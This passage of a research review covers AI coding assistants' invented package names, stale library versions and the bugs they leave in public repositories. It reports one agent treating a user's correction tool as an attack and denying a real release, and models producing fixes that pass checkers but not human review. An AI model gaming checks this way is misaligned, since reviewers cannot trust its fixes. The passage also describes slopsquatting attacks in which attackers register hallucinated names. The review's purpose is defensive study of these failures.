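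A proper count would take a lot of work. Many names missing from PyPI and npm belong to companies' private packages or to modules within the project. Others existed until their authors withdrew them, including 15 of the npm names in Churilov's test. Researchers would have to exclude all of these and then trace each remaining name back through its commits, as Eriksen did for one name.

Once an invented package name is in a file, a model that reads the file may well treat the package as real. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models for help with an npm package that did not exist, and 16 complied. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the study's lowest error rate, described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product, which would give a reader less reason to check it.

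Djire and colleagues saw the same weakness in eight small open models. Putting made-up names in the prompt raised the share of recommendations that were invented by up to 45 percentage points. That share reached 81–95% for Ruby, the most vulnerable of the four languages tested. Both studies placed the false name in the user's request, but a skill file or README also becomes part of the model's context, so an agent could copy a false name from there into new files.

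### Who registers the names

By 7 November 2026, about six months after Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or 1.1%. Registration took a median of 89 days for the names that Churilov had never published.

At least one of the 25 packages was an attack, which npm removed because it contained malware. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22, so the number of attacks could be from one to 23. Researchers and security companies also register invented names to prevent attackers from using them, as Eriksen did.

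Churilov tested whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, using a list that was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. The list contained the names that all five models had invented, and Churilov compared it with unpublished names that exactly four of the models had invented. Among names of similar length and frequency, people had registered none of the 87 public names and two of the 101 private ones.

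This comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It had a good chance of detecting one only if publication raised the registered share from 1% to about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, which makes a very large increase unlikely but still allows a two-point rise, enough to triple the normal rate if that rate is 1%. Few people may have noticed the list, since the archived copy was downloaded only 20 times. Attackers also have little need for a published list because they can collect names by prompting the models.

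The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages. For 13 of them, all on npm, the registry had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder. When Socket reviewed Churilov's earlier list, it judged a name held this way to be safe from attackers. The other ten were on PyPI, which had deleted the packages, and it is unclear whether anyone could register those names again. The original malware may have been unrelated to AI, because attackers were registering misspelled versions of popular package names long before models recommended packages.

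*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes HalluSquatting, a related attack that exploits models' mistakes about who owns a GitHub repository. Six models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for a sample of repositories published in 2025, but 0.9% of the time for ones from before 2019.

### Keeping invented names out of the answer

The simplest remedies don't need a package registry. Li and Gao told models to confirm that the packages in their code existed and then write the code again. This roughly halved the rate of invented packages without much changing the number of packages the models suggested. Djire and colleagues found that making a model always choose the most probable next word, instead of picking partly at random, gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and making useful suggestions.

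Giving the model information from the registry before it answers does not reliably reduce invented package names. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the share of invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, also had mixed results with five small open models. The share fell from 8.39% to 5.77% for DeepSeek-Coder but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3.25% to 3.33%. Answers took 10–70% longer. The retrieved text lists some real packages, but the model can still name packages that aren't in it.

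A tool can also check the package names in an answer and ask for a new answer if any don't exist. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, did this for up to five rounds, each time giving the model a list of names to avoid. They used prompts that had produced invented names in more than half of all attempts. The share of answers with at least one invented name fell by only about 30% on average, and for DeepSeek-Coder it was still 52%. A stricter tool could delete every name that fails the check, but the code might then lack a package it needs.

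**Constrained decoding** makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted name in the first place. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time and gives every possible next fragment a probability. After the words `pip install`, PackMonitor compares each candidate with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages and blocks those that could no longer lead to a listed name. If p(v) is the model's probability for fragment v, and A is the set of fragments still allowed, the new probability is

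p′(v) = p(v) / (the sum of p(u) over all u in A) for v in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the list contained only `numpy` and `numba`, and the model had written `num`. If it gave `eric` a probability of 60%, `py` 30% and `ba` 10%, PackMonitor would rule out `eric` and raise the other two to 75% and 25%. The resulting name is certain to be on the list, but the model would most likely have written `numeric`, and the substitute may be useless for the task.

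PackMonitor reduced the share of invented package names to zero for all five models, as it must if the list is complete and correct. Answers took 7–28% longer. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, did not change, as expected, because those problems ask for functions and PackMonitor acts only on install commands. It does not cover import lines, dependency files, or the work of agents, so it misses most of the places where an invented name would enter a repository. It also needs control over how the model picks each fragment of text, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

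Another approach is to change the model itself. Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented package names, which cut its rate of inventing them from 16.14% to 2.66%. But the share of HumanEval problems it solved also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with **adaptive unlearning**. The model writes answers, and a program checks the package names in them against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written without it. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and repeats the process, so that it doesn't learn to handle only one wording.

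For a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, the invented share fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. For one with 16 billion parameters, the invented share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score dropped by 4.2 points. The team trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of those 20 tasks. The results therefore show that the effect holds when the tasks are reworded, but they don't show whether it extends to new tasks.

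The **model editing** study did test new tasks. Its method, BOUND, finds the five parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented over real names, and trains a small add-on for each. An edit based on 50 prompts takes under two minutes and adds about 731 kilobytes. Across three open models, it cut the share of invented names by 65% when the models recommended packages for tasks they had not been trained on, and by 34% when they wrote install commands. The reduction was smallest when they wrote code, which is the kind of output people commit to repositories. There the share fell by only 13%, from about 26% to 23% on these difficult prompts. HumanEval scores changed little, falling by about 1.4 points for two models and rising by 0.6 for the third.

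Liu and colleagues also show that a low rate of invented names can be misleading. An older editing method reduced Llama 3.1's rate to zero for install commands, but the model also stopped recommending real packages.

### When the invented name exists

All these methods need a way to tell which names are real, and most use the registry. If an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup succeeds and the name passes as real. The repair tool in *Names Can Hurt* has this weakness because it acts only when PyPI has no package by that name. PackMonitor would allow the name once someone updated its list.

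An existence check catches invented package names that nobody has registered, which would fail to install anyway, but it misses the harmful ones that an attacker has already registered. It is still worth running before code or instructions are published. If an unregistered name is removed from a skill file, people who later copy the file won't be exposed when an attacker registers that name.

Unlearning can make the problem worse if an attacker has registered an invented name before training begins. The checking program then marks the name as real, and the training makes the model more likely to suggest it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and recommend training with a copy of the registry that someone has checked for attackers' packages. Churilov's figures suggest that few names would be affected, but even one malicious package can cause harm.

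Inspecting the package by hand may not help either. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a convincing README, documentation and a GitHub repository. A company can protect itself better by allowing only packages on a pre-approved list, which PackMonitor can also use, but someone then has to review every new package before anyone can use it.

Release dates offer a simpler test. In the BOUND experiments, a package counted as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. A package that appeared later cannot be in the model's training data, so a model that names one without looking it up has probably made up the name. All 25 registered names in Churilov's data would fail this test, because each package appeared after the model had generated its name. The test would also reject every genuine package released after the cutoff, which is a problem for agents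 that look packages up. The protection is also temporary, since a malicious package registered in 2026 and still online will pass the test for a model with a 2027 cutoff.

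## Do assistants keep outdated code and library versions in circulation?

Language models often write code for old versions of a library, and they tend to pick an old version when they have to name one from memory. Most of the evidence comes from test prompts. In pull requests to public projects, agents choose versions with known security flaws somewhat more often than people do. Nobody appears to have counted the deprecated calls that agents commit.

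### Why a model writes the old call

PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has a function that finds the best approximate solution to a set of equations. Its maintainers have replaced it twice. They deprecated the original, `torch.gels`, in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated that as well:

```python
result = torch.lstsq(rhs, matrix)         # deprecated in June 2021
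result = torch.linalg.lstsq(matrix, rhs)  # its replacement
```

The new function takes its two inputs in the opposite order, so changing only the name would break the program.

GitHub code used to train a model will include working programs that use each of the three names. Often nobody updates or deletes a file from 2020, so it stays online unchanged. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

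Programmers can put off replacing deprecated calls because the calls usually keep running for a while. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods in 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases, the original call still ran after the library had announced the deprecation. By August 2025, 753 of the 830 had lost their original definition, stopped working, or both. Until an old call stops working, code that uses it still passes its tests, and people keep publishing it.

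If a deprecated call is more common in training data than its replacement, a model will tend to use it, even if the model's knowledge cutoff came after the change. Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated calls and their replacements, and collected 9,022 functions that used an old call and 19,103 that used a new one. Although the new calls were more common overall, the models they tested still wrote many old ones, partly because a model continues in the style of the code it is given. Results differed markedly depending on whether a function's opening lines came from outdated or current code. An assistant working on an old project is therefore more likely to add old calls to it.

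### How often models use deprecated calls

Wang and colleagues cut each of those 28,125 functions off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, write the next line. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rate of deprecated usage as 25–38% across eight Python libraries. Every prompt stopped where either a deprecated call or its replacement belonged, so this rate is not the share of deprecated calls in ordinary AI-written code.

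Naming the version in the prompt doesn't reliably help. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each specify a library version, mostly one released before the models' training cutoffs. In one, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, but it used the setting `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The strongest models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about half of the problems.

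Success rates typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when a model was given the error message from a failed test and tried again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 48.8% to 65.9%. Agents that run their own code should therefore correct many outdated calls that fail, but they have much less reason to change a call that still works and only prints a warning.

Ashik and colleagues tested models on 270 library changes released after December 2023, which were too recent for the models to have learned about. The prompt described each change. On average, the models adopted the change in 74.64% of their answers, and 42.55% of those answers ran. With the library's full documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran. Having the model reason first or check its own answer added about 11 percentage points. When a model failed to adopt a change, it used the old call only 16.4% of the time. More often (42.1%),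 it left out the updated function.

These models are all old now, so the three studies provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. A study mainly about version numbers gives some indirect evidence about models from early 2026.

### Version numbers from memory

A program's list of dependencies can name an exact version, such as `requests==2.31.0`. Everyone who installs the program then gets that release, even if a later one fixes a security flaw. Publicly known flaws in particular products each have an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue.

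In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models choose safe library versions. They gave the models PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. In one mode, the model had to write a version in a comment beside each import. In the other, it wrote a separate `requirements.txt` file, where Python programmers usually list dependencies.

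The format strongly affected whether a model specified a library's version. GPT-5.4 specified one for 95% of libraries in comments but only 6% in requirements files. Across the ten models, the rates ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% in comments and from 6.45% to 59.19% in requirements files.

The versions in the comments were old, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the knowledge cutoff, depending on the model. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the cutoffs for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, which their developers don't publish, come from asking the models. The release dates are more informative. Kimi's median version came out in July 2023 and Qwen3.5's in June 2023, although their supposed cutoffs are 21 months apart. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, lagged by about 16 months.

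The models also favoured the same releases. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions they gave were 2.31.0, and for numpy, 43% were 1.24.3. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest this is because releases that have been out for years appear in many more tutorials and dependency files than recent ones. About 11% of the versions in comments did not exist. A common one was 4.8.0 of the image library opencv-python, whose real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

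In comment mode, 36.70–55.70% of tasks included at least one library version with a known CVE. Most of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical. Depending on the model, 72–91% of the CVEs were public before its training cutoff, so the training data could have included the warnings, but the models still wrote the vulnerable version numbers.

The share of vulnerable tasks is a poor estimate for everyday code because the team used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. Where a model gave no version, they also filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in that. In requirements files, GPT-5.4 named a version for 6% of the libraries, yet 28.1% of the tasks counted as vulnerable, so most of the flaws must have been in the newest releases. When GPT-5.4 chose nearly all the versions itself, in comments, the figure was 46.2%. The 18-point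 difference better estimates the added risk of relying on the model's memory, although the model may not have used the same libraries in both modes.

The same rule probably explains why Django 6.0.1 is the vulnerable version the ten models "specified" most often, since it came out after most of their training cutoffs. Requests 2.31.0 and Flask 2.3.3, also near the top of the list, are old enough for the models to have chosen them. Even a real CVE may do no harm if the program never uses the affected part of the library.

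Many of the old versions would not install together or needed a module that Python 3.12 had removed. On a second set of tasks, which came with tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's code passed 48.76% of the time with a requirements file and 7.32% with versions in comments. Failures like these limit how far the mistake spreads, because somebody has to correct the version before the program will run. An old release that has a known flaw but installs normally is more likely to stay in a project.

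PinTrace also gives a rough idea of how often newer models use calls that no longer exist. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro left most library versions out of their requirements files, so the team mostly checked their code against the latest releases. In 56–70 of each model's 1,000 tasks, the first error was a missing function or other attribute. Libraries had presumably removed some of these, but the models may have invented others, and some errors may have been false alarms. Deprecated calls that still work would not cause this error.

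### Agents that look versions up

Agents can check a registry before they choose a version, but PinTrace did not test them. In the autumn of 2026, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did 60 tasks three times. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning any package, and *YUL* counted a version as stale if it ruled out the latest release. Among runs in which the agent added the expected dependency, Opus gave a stale version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

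| Where the dependency came from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go modules | 10% | 13% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |

The agents did well where a standard command finds the newest release, such as `npm install` for JavaScript, which they could run without typing a version. GitHub Actions, which supplies ready-made steps for automatic testing and publishing, has no such command. Both agents therefore wrote steps like `actions/checkout@v4` from memory, when the latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

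For Java, Opus checked the Maven registry before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Looking up a version can also go wrong, as when DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index.

A stale version in this test is not necessarily vulnerable, or even a mistake. Both agents usually chose an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7, because newer releases would not work there. The npm figures rest on only nine runs for Opus and eight for DeepSeek. Still, there were no stale Python versions in 44 runs, a very different result from PinTrace, where models had to recall versions for Python code from memory. PinTrace's rates probably don't apply to agents that have good package tools and use them.

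### What agents propose in public projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, all in popular GitHub projects. It checks each new or updated version against vulnerabilities already public when the pull request was made.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
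| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions for which a fixed release existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable versions that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to repair, since moving to a new major version often requires changes to the program. This fits with agents starting from older releases. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

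The second comparison is less convincing than the first. Singla and colleagues did not know whether agents and people were doing similar tasks. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, so the human sample may include large updates made only to replace old packages. The counts also include any pull requests that maintainers refused. The study came out in January 2026, so it does not cover the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested.

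Even so, 2.46% is far below the 33–46% of library versions that were vulnerable in the PinTrace results for comment mode. Several differences between the studies would tend to make Singla and colleagues' figure lower. They included packages with no history of vulnerabilities and did not count flaws that became public after the pull request. The agents were also working in existing projects, where they could see which versions were already in use.

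*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library, and that 75% of the new libraries came with a version constraint. Singla and colleagues, however, classified 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes as additions. The two teams probably counted different things. A single pull request can add many entries to dependency files, and a package that is new to one file may already be in use elsewhere in the project.

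When developers accept an outdated library version from an agent, they add a new reference to an old release to public code. A file written in 2026 that specifies a 2023 release counts as recent when training data is selected by date. Nobody has tested whether such files make later models keep suggesting old releases for longer than human-written files from 2023 would on their own.

### Keeping old versions out of a project

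Telling models to avoid versions with known CVEs had little effect in the PinTrace tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues then tried supplying specific version numbers instead. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version for five of the ten models.

| Model | No help | Told to avoid CVEs | Given version numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
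| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

For each library, the team gave the models the version number of the newest release without a known CVE or, if they found none, usually the release with the fewest CVEs. Some risk remained, partly because the models added libraries that weren't on the list and chose those versions themselves. Supplying version numbers also made the code much more likely to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on the tasks with tests rose from 7.32% to about 46%. Adding documentation for the supplied versions made little further difference.

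YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, looks up the latest version numbers automatically. It intercepts an agent's attempt to write a dependency file or run an install command, and compares each version with the latest release in the registry. If the agent tries to write `numpy==1.26.4` when the latest release is 2.5.4, YUL blocks the change and returns the newer number, and the agent tries again. YUL also blocks package names that no registry lists.

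With YUL installed, Opus ended with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first gave a stale version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible attack because the suggested release was newer than anything in its training data. Once, it denied that version 7 of a GitHub action existed. Opus accepted the same kind of correction without objection. Claude Code tells the model that such messages come from the user's own checks, but OpenCode does not.

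Always taking the newest release also has risks. In PinTrace, many of the latest releases had known flaws too. Some projects wait a few days before updating so that others have time to notice a faulty or malicious release, but YUL would push an agent to update at once. A rule that accepts any version without a known vulnerability would allow this delay but miss flaws that nobody has reported yet.

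### Removing old calls from the model's output

A current version number doesn't help if the code still uses a call that the current version has dropped. Wang, Huang and colleagues' tool, ReplaceAPI, corrects deprecated calls while the model is writing. When one appears, the tool substitutes the new name from a list of replacements and has the model rewrite the rest of the line, including the inputs. This fixed more than 85% of deprecated calls for every open model they tested.

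In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that someone has to keep the list up to date, and that users must wait while the tool checks each completion. The model may also get the new function's inputs wrong, since it has not learned how the function works. The researchers instead changed the model itself, with a method called AdaLoRA-L. It trains the model to write the replacement, but adjusts only the layers that matter for that call, to preserve other knowledge. Outputs on unrelated code changed less than with an earlier version of the method that adjusted all the layers.

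AdaLoRA-L did badly in a later comparison by a team with several of the same members. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tested it against eight unlearning methods, which train a model to stop writing the old call without requiring any particular replacement. The best overall was Gradient Difference. Let L(old) be the model's loss on lines containing the deprecated call, and L(keep) its loss on acceptable lines that it had written for the same code. The loss is high when the model considers a line improbable. Training tries to reduce

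L(keep) − L(old),

which makes the acceptable lines more likely and the deprecated ones less likely.

The next table gives the share of completions that contained a deprecated call, measured on code kept out of training, and the share of problems solved on HumanEval, the standard coding test. The starting rates of deprecated calls are high because the researchers used only prompts that had led the model to write the deprecated call at least once in five attempts.

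| Model | Measure | Original | Gradient Difference | AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | Deprecated calls | 33.9% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| | HumanEval | 51.8% | 51.2% | 4.3% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | Deprecated calls | 28.1% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| | HumanEval | 31.7% | 31.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) | Deprecated calls | 30.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| | HumanEval | 57.3% | 57.9% | 0.0% |

AdaLoRA-L nearly eliminated the deprecated calls but left the models almost unable to program. Liu, He and colleagues think that training a model on thousands of fixed replacements changed far more than the intended calls. Gradient Difference did little harm to HumanEval performance, but it did not always get the model to use the recommended function. Qwen2.5-Coder's use of the replacement rose from 20% to 36% of completions, while StarCoder2's barely changed.

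All three models are small, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on the much larger models behind commercial assistants. Calls that a library deprecated after the model's cutoff were also considerably harder to remove than those deprecated earlier. A developer who relied on unlearning would have to repeat it as libraries changed.

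## How many bugs and insecure patterns from assistants stay in public projects?

Liu and colleagues used static analysis to check 302,579 commits with an AI marker and found that they had added 484,366 issues, most of them untidy code rather than bugs. Of the issues the team could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. People also leave faults in code, and studies disagree about whether AI-written or human-written code is worse.

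### Tracing an issue to a commit

The team searched a record of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026. They kept projects with at least 100 stars and examined only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, excluding tests, documentation and copied-in packages. That left 6,299 repositories. Copilot and Claude accounted for about 85% of the marked commits, and Cursor, Gemini and Devin for the rest.

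Liu and colleagues ran the same checkers on the files each commit changed, using the versions from before and after the commit. They used Pylint and ESLint to find bugs and untidy code, and Semgrep to find security problems. If a warning appeared in both versions at about the same line, they treated it as an existing problem. They attributed only new warnings to the commit, and only those on lines it had changed. If an old warning was missing from the new version, they counted it as fixed.

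In librealsense, for example, Copilot replaced a number with the name `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` but never defined it. The undefined variable appears only in the later version, on a line that Copilot changed, so that commit introduced the issue.

To see whether an issue remained, the team ran the checkers on the latest version of the file, even if someone had renamed it. They looked for the same warning with similar code around it, because line numbers shift as people edit. The librealsense issue would count as gone because a maintainer later added the missing definition, although the line that caused the issue is unchanged. The `shell=True` call would also count as gone, because a later commit removed it.

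### Mostly untidy code

| Type of issue | Issues added | Share of issues | Commits that added any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

A **code smell** makes code harder to understand or change but doesn't necessarily break it. The most common one was an error handler that catches every kind of failure. Claude Code added one to ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages. If a data file failed to load, the handler did nothing, which could hide a serious problem. Many other smells, such as unused variables, are nearly harmless.

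The share of commits that added at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. People may use the two for different work, so these rates don't establish that Copilot would add fewer issues on the same work.

Only about one commit in 180 added correctness issues, but those commits added more than 17 each on average. Over four-fifths of these issues were undefined variables or references. A checker can give a separate warning each time a program uses the same undefined name, so the 28,931 warnings may come from far fewer mistakes.

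The security issues range from real vulnerabilities to code that is only risky. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that included a user-supplied table name, which could let an attacker run commands on the database. The `shell=True` call in hysteria2 was only a potential risk, but it also counted as a security issue. Liu and colleagues don't say how many issues were of each kind. The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for building a file path from several parts, which is dangerous only if an outsider controls one of them.

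Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged about 86% to be real. A real warning can still be minor, so this check doesn't show how many issues were worth fixing.

An older study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* by Schreiber and Tippe (2025), covered only security weaknesses. They searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and checked 7,703 files with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. In 87.9% of the files, CodeQL gave no warnings that corresponded to a CWE, an entry in a standard list of types of weakness. Such warnings appeared in 16–19% of Python files and about 9% of JavaScript files. Nearly all the code came from ChatGPT, so the results mostly describe code that people copied from a chatbot, not code written by agents.

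### What is still there

Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of the issues, and 105,364 of them were still present, or roughly one remaining issue for every three marked commits.

| Age of the issue | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group has a slightly higher share of its issues left than the newest group, though it would have the lowest share if people removed issues at a steady pace. This suggests that most issues either disappear within weeks or stay for a long time, but the groups also differ in their projects and assistants.

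Individual cases fit that pattern. Somebody fixed the silent error handler in ArchiveBox within hours. In firecrawl, a web-crawling tool with more than 98,000 stars, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, so the code crashed whenever it reached that line. That bug stayed for 42 days before it was fixed. In December 2024, Devin also added a web request with no time limit to a search tool from the company crewAI, which means the program can wait forever if the server never responds. The request was still there when the team checked.

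Issues also count as gone when someone deletes or completely rewrites the file they were in, even if nobody had noticed them. The team scanned every branch of each repository, so an issue on an unmerged branch could count as gone without ever having been in the main version.

The 22.7% survival rate is uncertain. The error rates that Liu and colleagues published imply that people found 48 of 99 sampled issues still present, and that the program detected 39 of those and wrongly reported six others as present. Correcting for such errors as Daniotti and colleagues did for their classifier would lower the overall survival rate to about 16%. But nearly half of the sampled issues had survived, about twice the rate for the whole dataset. The sample came from commits that the researchers had verified one by one, so a few enormous commits probably had less influence on it. If so, the survival rate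 for issues in ordinary commits may be higher than 22.7%.

The projects that Liu and colleagues studied aren't typical either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, attributes about 2.2 million commits to just three agents (Copilot's, Claude Code and Google's Jules). Most of that work was therefore outside the projects in their study. A project with few users has fewer people to report bugs, and mistakes in an abandoned project stay unfixed. Mistakes may well survive more often in the small repositories that make up most of a crawl.

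### Issues that assistants removed

The same marked commits also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. But they added more of the serious problems than they fixed, both correctness issues and security issues, with about 1.5 security issues added for each one fixed.

The method probably makes the assistants look better than they are. It counted a warning as added only if it was on a changed line, but it counted any warning that disappeared from a changed file as fixed. When an assistant replaced an old function with a new one, all the smells in the old one were counted as fixed. A long insertion could also make an old warning count as fixed by pushing it so far down the file that the program no longer matched it.

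Removing a warning also doesn't always improve the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that when a model tries to satisfy a single automatic measure, it sometimes produces fixes that pass the checker but not human review.

### How human code compares

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-generated code with human code. They considered human code too hard to identify, because developers can use AI without leaving a marker.

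Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, avoided this problem by using older code for comparison. They identified AI-written functions and files through comments, much as Schreiber and Tippe had. For each one, they chose up to two pieces of code that predated the project's first known AI commit. These were in the same language, from the same or a nearby folder, and of similar length where possible.

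CodeQL gave 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost the same, at 0.514 for AI-written code and 0.520 for human-written code. But AI-written code had more high-risk warnings in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. Human-written code had more passwords and other secrets left in it.

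Unused or ineffective code caused 45% of the warnings for AI-written code and 51% of those for human-written code. These faults have CWE numbers too, although they are rarely a security risk. The 12.1% of files in which Schreiber and Tippe found a weakness may therefore include many that pose no security risk.

Mao and colleagues' comparison is the most careful available, but it may not apply to agents. Much of the AI-written code came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The person who added it to the project wrote a comment crediting the source, so they had probably read the code. Many pull requests from agents get no recorded human review. The human-written code was also older, and a project's standards can change over time.

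CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, got the opposite result. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written without. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, security issues were about 1.5 times as frequent in the AI group, and mistakes in handling passwords were nearly twice as frequent.

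The two results can both be true, because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request and Mao and colleagues counted them per line. Commits with AI help tend to be larger. If pull requests with AI help are also larger, they will contain more issues even when each line is just as good. However, CodeRabbit's sample was small, and the company benefits if customers believe AI-written code needs more review.

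Checkers flag defects in much of the code written by people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written code with code from three models and found at least one defect in 55% of the human Python samples. The human samples had more Python defects in total than those of two models and fewer than those of the third. Most of the human defects were in how parts of a program connect, while the models often wrote functions with unused inputs.

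Another approach is to compare the same projects before and after they adopt an assistant. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that started using Cursor. The projects produced code much faster for a while, then lost most of that gain, but the increase in static analysis warnings lasted. Part of that increase could come from the projects having more code. For a training corpus, the total number of mistakes matters as well as the rate. If assistants make as many mistakes per line as people but write far more lines, the number of mistakes in public code still rises.

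### Whether AI-written lines last

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also compared how long AI-written and human-written lines stay in a project. It followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. In its main comparison, taken from an earlier study and weighting each pull request equally, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines by the end of 2025.

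Earlier studies had conflicting results, so the team repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying, for example, how to track a line and what counts as a change. In almost every version, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. The results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the method. In some versions, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code, but the difference mostly disappeared once the team accounted for how often lines in the same repository change together.

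A line of code may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it, so its survival doesn't show that it is good. A better sign of quality would be how often later commits fix bugs in the code, but that is hard to measure. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Xia and Miller of 182 repositories, in which agents' code received bug fixes at about 1.5 times the rate of human code. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes.

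Automatic sorting of commits can go badly wrong. In one test, the team's program searched commit messages for "auth" as a sign of preventive work, but the search matched the `Co-authored-by` line that agents leave. As a result, people appeared to change agents' code for preventive reasons far more often than they changed human code for those reasons.

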